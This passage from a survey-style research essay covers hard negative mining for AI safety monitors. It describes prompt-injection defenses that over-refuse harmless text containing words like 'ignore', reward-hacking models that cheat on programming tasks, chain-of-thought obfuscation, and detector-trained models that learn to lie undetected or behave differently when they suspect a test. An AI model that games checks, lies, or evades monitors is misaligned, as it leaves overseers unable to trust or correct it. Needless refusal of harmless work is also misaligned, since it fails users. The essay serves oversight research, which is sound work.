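|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined only | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated only | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, simply mixed | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Both, with Zhang and colleagues' remedies | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

Adding three generated documents made the model worse on three of the four benchmarks. About 24% of the generated documents formed clusters separate from all real documents, so the model could recognize them by their style. As it learned to do so, the weight of each generated document in training fell more than a thousandfold, while the mined documents remained difficult. The generated documents still affected the model's parameters, but increasingly in ways that had little to do with relevance.

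Zhang and colleagues used two remedies. First, they had a language model list what a relevant document had to contain and then write one in the style of real documents that violated one requirement, for example by naming the wrong year. This cut the share in separate clusters from 24% to 3%. Second, they changed the training objective so that a document's score would reveal less about whether it was real or generated. Each remedy alone raised the TriviaQA score by less than one point over mined negatives, and the two together raised it by 2.3 points.

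Defenses against prompt injection show similar shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested language models trained to reject injected instructions. They added a single word to harmless prompts, either one that is common in attacks, such as "override", or an unrelated technical word of similar length. The attack words raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, but the technical words did not.

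A request's position in the prompt also affected whether it was refused. When Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama model trained with a defense called StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ, the model refused the second question 4% of the time. The attacks in the training data often came at the end of a prompt, so the model seems to have learned to refuse whatever comes last.

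*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that StruQ also led a model to refuse about 70% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore", including a note on ignoring whitespace when comparing files. These defenses change the language model itself and do not depend on mining, but a separate monitor trained on similar attacks could learn the same shortcuts.

Monitors can avoid excessive flagging. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several separate monitors on harmless prompts that contain one to three suspicious words. When the prompts contained three such words, Granite flagged 10.6% of them, Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5%, and two other monitors flagged none.

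The usual remedy, which both Sangfor and Gupta et al. used, is to add harmless examples that match the attacks in everything except harm. HASTE applies its alterations to harmless prompts, but GPT-4o writes only the attacks, so the monitor could still have identified them by their style.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) show that the benefit of matching can be narrow. They trained a prompt injection detector and tested it on two sets of harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. They wrote one set themselves and drew the other from public collections of conversations and instructions. They then retrained the detector with 419 more harmless examples, which resembled the set they had written but did not overlap with it.

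| Harmless test prompts | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

A developer who tested only on prompts like those in the pool would think the problem was solved. When Shire and Kim applied the retrained detector's threshold to the original detector, the original's false positive rate hardly changed, so retraining had done more than make the detector lenient. But the retrained detector had learned to recognize one kind of harmless prompt, not the general difference between discussing an attack and making one. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public collections, which is the obvious next step for a developer with access to real traffic.

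Adding disguised attacks to the training data can also make a monitor suspicious of harmless prompts with a similar form. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 labeled prompts and taught it to write a short analysis before its verdict. Its recall on disguised harmful prompts rose from 51.3% to 92.1%, but its false alarms on 945 harmless prompts rose from 34 (or 44, based on the precision they report) to 142. The new false alarms were on prompts that looked like attacks, such as a story about a hacking competition. Lin and colleagues did not mine the training prompts from the monitor's own errors, and 773 of the 1,000 were harmful, which alone could have made the monitor flag more prompts.

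### When the pool is half attacks

The effect of the training mix follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a share t of the training examples is harmful, but only a share p of real traffic is. A well-calibrated monitor that gives an exchange a score s implies odds of s/(1 − s) that it is harmful, but only for the training mix. For real traffic, the odds are

s/(1 − s) · [p/(1 − p)] / [t/(1 − t)].

HASTE trains on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, so t is 0.5, and its scores reflect that base rate. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful in use, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%.

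The formula assumes that the harmful and harmless examples in the pool resemble those in real traffic. Mining breaks this assumption because it selects the most difficult examples of both kinds. No simple formula can then convert the monitor's score into a probability, so the developer has to set the threshold by measurement.

This recalibration is fairly easy because almost all real traffic is harmless. The developer scores 100,000 recent exchanges and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags only the 100 highest-scoring ones. The false positive rate is then at most about 0.1%, even if nobody has labeled the sample. The developer can then measure recall at that threshold for each family of known attacks.

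Retraining a monitor may make its old threshold useless. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed, and chose the best threshold for each copy on a validation set. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five copies performed about equally well.

Recalibration helps when a monitor ranks inputs well but has a badly placed threshold. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Meta's Prompt Guard 2 ranked prompts better than a competitor (AUC 0.931 versus 0.853) but caught only 13.6% of attacks at its default threshold. A lower threshold could have made it much more useful.

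Recalibration cannot fix a monitor that ranks harmless prompts as high as attacks. In one of Shire and Kim's runs, 32% of the harmless prompts about security scored at least 0.9, as high as many attacks. They tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, and none kept the false alarm rate on the public prompts at or below 10% with an F1 of at least 0.95. Fixing these errors requires different training data or a different monitor.

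### Keeping what the monitor already knew

A neural network that trains only on new examples can lose skills it had before, because the training changes weights that those skills depend on. This is called catastrophic forgetting, a term that *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) traces to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. One remedy is replay, in which the developer stores some old examples and mixes them into each new round of training. Other methods penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

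A random sample of old attacks may include too few of the rare kinds. Suppose a developer has 10,000 old attacks, of which 50 use a cipher, and replays a random 500. On average, only two or three of those would use a cipher, and the monitor may get worse at detecting such attacks. If the old attacks fall into 20 families, replaying 25 from each would keep the rare ones in training without increasing the total.

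The monitor also needs to train on old harmless examples. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports that training Prompt Guard 2 on the paper's own data raised the model's false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text from 0 to 47% within three passes. The rate was still 0 after the first pass, so stopping earlier would also have helped.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) limits forgetting by changing only a small part of the network. The guardrail treats prompts that look unlike its training data as possible new jailbreaks and trains on them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best defense against a new kind of attack. Afterwards, its median F1 on the original kind of data was 85%, compared with 80% for an updated Llama Guard, and that score varied by only 0.4% during the updates. This is good evidence that a monitor can learn new attacks without losing its original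 skills, but weaker evidence that it remembers the jailbreaks from earlier updates, because the test didn't include them. In real traffic, unfamiliar prompts can also be harmless, so someone would have to check their labels.

Recall on an old attack can fall after retraining simply because the monitor flags less traffic overall. A developer can test for this by lowering the threshold until the false positive rate returns to its old level, then measuring recall again. If recall recovers, the monitor can still detect the attack as well as before. If it stays low, the monitor has become worse at telling that attack from harmless traffic, and replaying old examples of it is the natural next step. In HASTE, recall on altered role-play attacks fell from 98.4% to 88.2% while the false positive rate fell from 72.4% to 9.7%, so the reduction in flagging could account for the whole drop in recall.

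## Whether a model trained under a monitor becomes honest or learns to evade

When a monitor flags an AI system's misbehavior, the developer can retrain the system, which isn't possible with users who try to get past a misuse monitor. Retraining may stop the misbehavior, or it may leave a model that misbehaves only in ways the monitor misses. The outcome depends largely on how the developer uses the flags.

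### Three levels of pressure

| Level | What the developer does with a flag | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Blocks the action or reports it | None |
| Selection and repair | Picks the model with fewer flags, or changes the training data to get fewer | Less of the misbehavior that the monitor catches |
| Reward | Subtracts a penalty during reinforcement learning | Every training step favors unflagged behavior |

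Developers can easily move from observation to selection and repair. A developer who reads the monitor's flags and then rewrites a training task that encouraged cheating has done this, even if the monitor isn't connected to the training software.

A mining loop can create this pressure without anyone planning it, because the developer can use the same record of misbehavior as a hard positive for the monitor and as an example for teaching the model what not to do. Suppose a model cheats on 200 of 10,000 tasks, crudely in 150 cases and subtly in 50. The developer's search finds all of the crude cases and none of the subtle ones, and the developer trains both the monitor and the model on the crude cases. Afterwards, the monitor catches 95% of crude cheating and 10% of subtle cheating, and the new model cheats crudely 10 times and subtly 50 times.

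| Results with the retrained monitor | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of cheating | 200 | 60 |
| Flagged | 147.5 | 14.5 |
| Missed | 52.5 | 45.5 |
| Recall | 74% | 24% |

The new model cheats less, and it has not learned to evade the monitor. But flags have fallen by 90% and missed cheating by only 13%, so a developer who measured progress by counting flags would greatly overestimate it. The developer could leave a known kind of cheating out of the repair and see whether it becomes rarer too. If it does, the model has probably learned something more general than avoiding the examples it saw.

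### What the reward favors

The pressure is strongest when the monitor's output enters the reward. In a simple version,

reward = task score − λ × flag,

where the flag is 1 if the monitor flags the attempt and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The table uses made-up numbers and λ = 1.

| Behavior | Task score | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 1% | 0.59 |
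| Open cheating | 1.0 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Unflagged cheating | 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, open cheating would earn a reward of 1.0, more than honest work. *Steering RL training* (2025) reports that without one, the small language model Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming problems in every run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps, and then cheated 79% of the time in tests.

With the penalty, honest work gets a much higher reward than open cheating, but unflagged cheating still gets the highest. Raising recall on open cheating from 90% to 99% would not change that. Catching half of the cheating that now goes unflagged would lower its average reward to 0.50, making honest work the best choice.

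More generally, let S_h and S_c be the task scores for honest work and cheating, f the false positive rate, and r the recall on one kind of cheating. Honest work earns more than that kind of cheating if

S_h − λf > S_c − λr, or r > f + (S_c − S_h)/λ.

With the numbers in the table, r has to exceed 41% for every kind of cheating the model is capable of. A monitor that catches 50% of each of 20 kinds meets this modest requirement, while one that catches 99% of 19 kinds and none of the 20th fails it despite an average recall of 94%. Mining can therefore raise average recall a great deal and still leave cheating as the model's best choice.

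Raising the penalty to λ = 10 lowers the required recall to 5%, but honest work then loses 0.10 to false flags, and no penalty can deter cheating that the monitor never flags.

A model may still end up honest when the reward favors cheating, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that the model tries. If cheating that the monitor misses would occur once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never including it, while a run of a million attempts would include it about ten times. A monitor that is good enough for a short run could therefore be inadequate for a longer one.

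### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as the chain of thought, often reveals a plan to cheat, which makes it useful for a monitor to read. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the best-known study of what happens when such a monitor's output is used in the training reward. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when a second language model found a plan to cheat in the first model's reasoning.

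With a small amount of this training, the model became more capable and better behaved. With too much, it still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor could no longer detect the cheating from the model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against applying strong training pressure to the chain of thought, even if this means giving up some improvement in behavior.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that penalizing only a model's final outputs can still lead it to obfuscate its reasoning, even though the monitor doesn't see that reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training can reinforce both. The paper proposes a remedy for each effect.

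Reasoning can become less useful to monitors even if no monitor influences training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. It also found that lower perplexity (better prediction of text) in the original model and some changes in architecture let models solve more problems without writing any reasoning. Control over reasoning and the ability to solve problems without it are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but increases in both suggest that monitoring becomes harder.

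The UK AI Security Institute expected a similar decline. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) concluded from interviews with 25 experts that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless developers intervene. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in tests of new models, many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

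Some of this damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is high when knowing the reasoning greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. Those models are an easier test than a model whose reasoning had become hard to monitor over a long commercial training run.

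### A lie detector in the training loop

Baker and colleagues showed that evasion can happen, but not what a developer would have to change to get honesty instead. Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied the conditions systematically in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer, and a lie that directly contradicts the background. Their detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They trained the probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

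The experiment imitates reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the detector alerts them. A lie that the detector misses is worth 2, the truth is worth 1, and a lie that it catches is worth −1. If the detector caught a share r of lies at random, the average lie would be worth

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r,

and the truth would be worth more as soon as r exceeded one third.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these preferences with two methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers without generating its own. The table shows three of the resulting models.

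| Training method | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models lied in the great majority of answers once recall fell below about 70%, although the formula suggests that this should happen only below one third. At 57% recall, a random lie is worth only 0.29, yet the model lied almost every time, probably because its lies were not random. GRPO strengthened the lies that scored well, which were the ones the detector missed. Average recall was therefore a poor guide, as in the example with 20 kinds of cheating. With DPO, the models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall, probably because they had no chance to search for lies that worked.

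The strength of a third factor, KL regularization, also mattered. It subtracts a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model:

J = R − β · D_KL,

where R is the reward, D_KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With recall around 70%, a β below 0.05 produced undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a higher β pushed lying towards zero. With recall around 90%, β made much less difference. The earlier version was fairly honest, so staying close to it meant staying fairly honest.

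These results are encouraging for the idea of mining a monitor until it is good enough to train against, since higher recall did produce honest models. But reaching that recall meant accepting more false positives. The detector's recall was about 91% at a false positive rate of 1% and only about 68% at 0.1%. If a developer had chosen the stricter threshold to save reviewers' time, recall would have fallen into the range where GRPO produced models that lied.

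The experiment was also easier than real monitoring in some respects. Every lie contradicted information in the prompt, and the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. Cundy and Gleave applied the detector to the original model's activations instead of the trained model's, so the model could affect the score only through the words it wrote. A model might be harder to catch if training could also change the activations the detector reads. The 8% figure may be slightly too high or too low, because the language model that judged the answers agreed with people 91% of the time.

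Larger models could become honest or learn to evade. Detectors that read activations tend to be more accurate on larger models, but Cundy and Gleave expect these models to learn evasion from fewer successful examples. They also doubt that strong KL regularization is practical for leading developers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studies cheating in programming, medical advice and biographies, but describes the general understanding of how to use monitors in training as limited.

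### Labels for intentional misbehavior

A mining loop needs someone to decide which missed examples are positives. Rowley and colleagues could do this easily, since every detection in a photograph of scenery was an error. But for a misbehavior monitor, it may be unclear whether an example is misbehavior.

Suppose an agent reports that its program runs twice as fast as the old one, but it measured the speed on the wrong file. If it noted in its reasoning that the right file gave a worse result, it cheated. If it didn't, it may have made an honest mistake. The actions are identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only actions can't distinguish them, and neither can a reviewer who labels those actions.

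Searching for hard positives makes this worse. A red team that tries to lower the monitor's score will start by removing any statement of bad intent, which often leaves a record that careful reviewers disagree about. The mined pool then fills with unclear cases, much as Redwood's pool filled with hints of injury instead of blatant injuries. Training on these cases could teach the monitor to flag ordinary mistakes, and a red-team success would no longer prove that the monitor had missed anything serious.

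Developers can avoid much of the ambiguity by labeling consequences instead of intentions. For example, a program can check in a test environment whether an agent copied a private file to a public server. A red team can then search for attempts that both cause the harm and pass the monitor, and everyone can agree on which ones count. However, this method misses harmful outcomes that nobody thought of in advance, and the outcomes it does detect may also come from innocent mistakes.

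A model's activations might eventually help reveal its intentions. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, which could separate some deliberate cases from accidents. But if a developer used a probe for this signal to label the mined examples, the next monitor would reproduce the probe's errors. Human reviewers would have to check the probe on cases where other evidence makes the intention clear, and it might work less well on unclear cases.

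### Behavior in tests and in use

Hard negative mining also assumes that the failures developers collect resemble those that occur in use. This assumption may not hold for a language model, which may behave differently if its input contains signs of a test, whereas people in photographs looked the same whether or not a researcher was testing a detector on them.

Tests of new models suggest that evasion is a real concern. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show whether the model acted on that possibility. But the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese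 news report.

Mining would become very inefficient if a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it doesn't suspect. A developer who wants 100 failures would need 10,000 test tasks if the model suspected none of them, and 250,000 if it suspected 96%. In the second case, the failures would all come from the 4% of tasks that seemed least like tests, and they may look quite different from the misbehavior that occurs in use.

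Using test results to repair a model adds a further risk. Rewarding good behavior in tests can strengthen good behavior in general or only the habit of behaving well in tests, because both earn the same reward. A developer would see fewer test failures either way.

Real traffic avoids most of this problem, but misbehavior in it is rare and unlabeled. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and considers red-teaming results. Recorded incidents are realistic but include only misbehavior that somebody noticed, whereas simulated attacks can cover misbehavior that has not yet happened but may be unrealistic. Audits can find hard positives in real work.

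OpenAI also monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This can reveal misbehavior before a model is deployed. The monitoring is pure observation only if the flags do not influence the run or later models. That may be hard to ensure, because the people who see the flags are trying to build better-behaved models. To measure alignment, OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with simulated deployments and adversarial audits, and it lists awareness of being tested among the issues with fixed tests.

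### Keeping one monitor in reserve

If one monitor's flags influence training, a second monitor whose flags do not can help show whether the model became honest or learned to evade. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the value of holding a test back. In its example, a developer has many ideas for training a well-behaved model, and 10% of them work. A test passes 90% of the well-behaved models and 10% of the others, but a badly behaved model can easily learn to pass it.

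If the developer penalizes failure during training, nearly every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is well behaved stays at about 10%. If the developer uses the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, the odds for a model that passes are

(10/90) · (90/10) = 1,

so the chance is 50%. Discarding failures selects among models without pushing each one towards passing.

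Discarding every model that fails the test makes training more expensive. If 10% of models are well-behaved, and the test passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest, then 18% of models pass and the developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses a hypothetical price of $10 billion per run, which would bring the average total to $56 billion. The benefit also shrinks quickly if good ideas are rare or the test is weak. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of ideas work and well-behaved models are twice as likely to pass, the chance that a passing model is well-behaved rises to only 2%.

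Reusing the test makes it less reliable. If none of the ideas works, each bad model still has a 10% chance of passing, so a developer who keeps trying has an 88% chance of at least one pass within 20 runs. The reply points out that ideas from the same research community probably succeed or fail together. Repeated failures should therefore make a developer doubt the whole approach rather than just move on to the next model.

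The reply mainly objects that training on the test might make more models well behaved. Suppose it raised the share of well-behaved models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless because every model passed. The developer would then have a 60% chance that its first model is well behaved, which is better than a 50% chance after five or six models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly argues that developers should be more open to training on signs of good behavior, but acknowledges that this training partly favors hidden misbehavior.

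Cundy and Gleave produced honest models by training against a detector, so MacDermott's description of the approach as "doomed" is too strong. But Cundy and Gleave knew which answers were lies. A developer without that knowledge would see few flags whether the model had become honest or learned to evade the detector. This is the best argument for keeping a separate monitor out of training, which Cundy and Gleave recommend even to developers who train under good conditions.

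A reserved monitor is useful only if it makes different errors from the monitor used in training. If both learned from the same pool of mined examples, a model that had learned to evade one would often evade the other. The reserved monitor therefore needs its own hard positives, preferably of kinds the developer hasn't used to repair the model, and perhaps a different input, such as activations instead of text.

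That means leaving some known misbehavior alone, at least for a while. When the reserved monitor flags something serious, the developer has to choose between repairing the model and preserving an independent measurement. If the failure is dangerous, the developer should repair the model, then treat the monitor as no longer independent and prepare another. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests a general rule for such repairs, "add, don't replace", meant to improve behavior without making the remaining problems harder for the developer to notice.

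Keeping a monitor separate from training also takes reliable engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI made a similar mistake with a grader that it used in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

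It can be hard to tell afterwards whether accidentally grading a model's reasoning during training did any harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers a case in which the reasoning reveals a bad goal in 0.1% of the graded attempts, or 15 in a million of all attempts, and the grader penalizes only those. The model could learn to leave the goal out of its reasoning while its average monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Checking would mean reading individual records from before and after the accident, because the change would barely affect an average over ordinary tasks.
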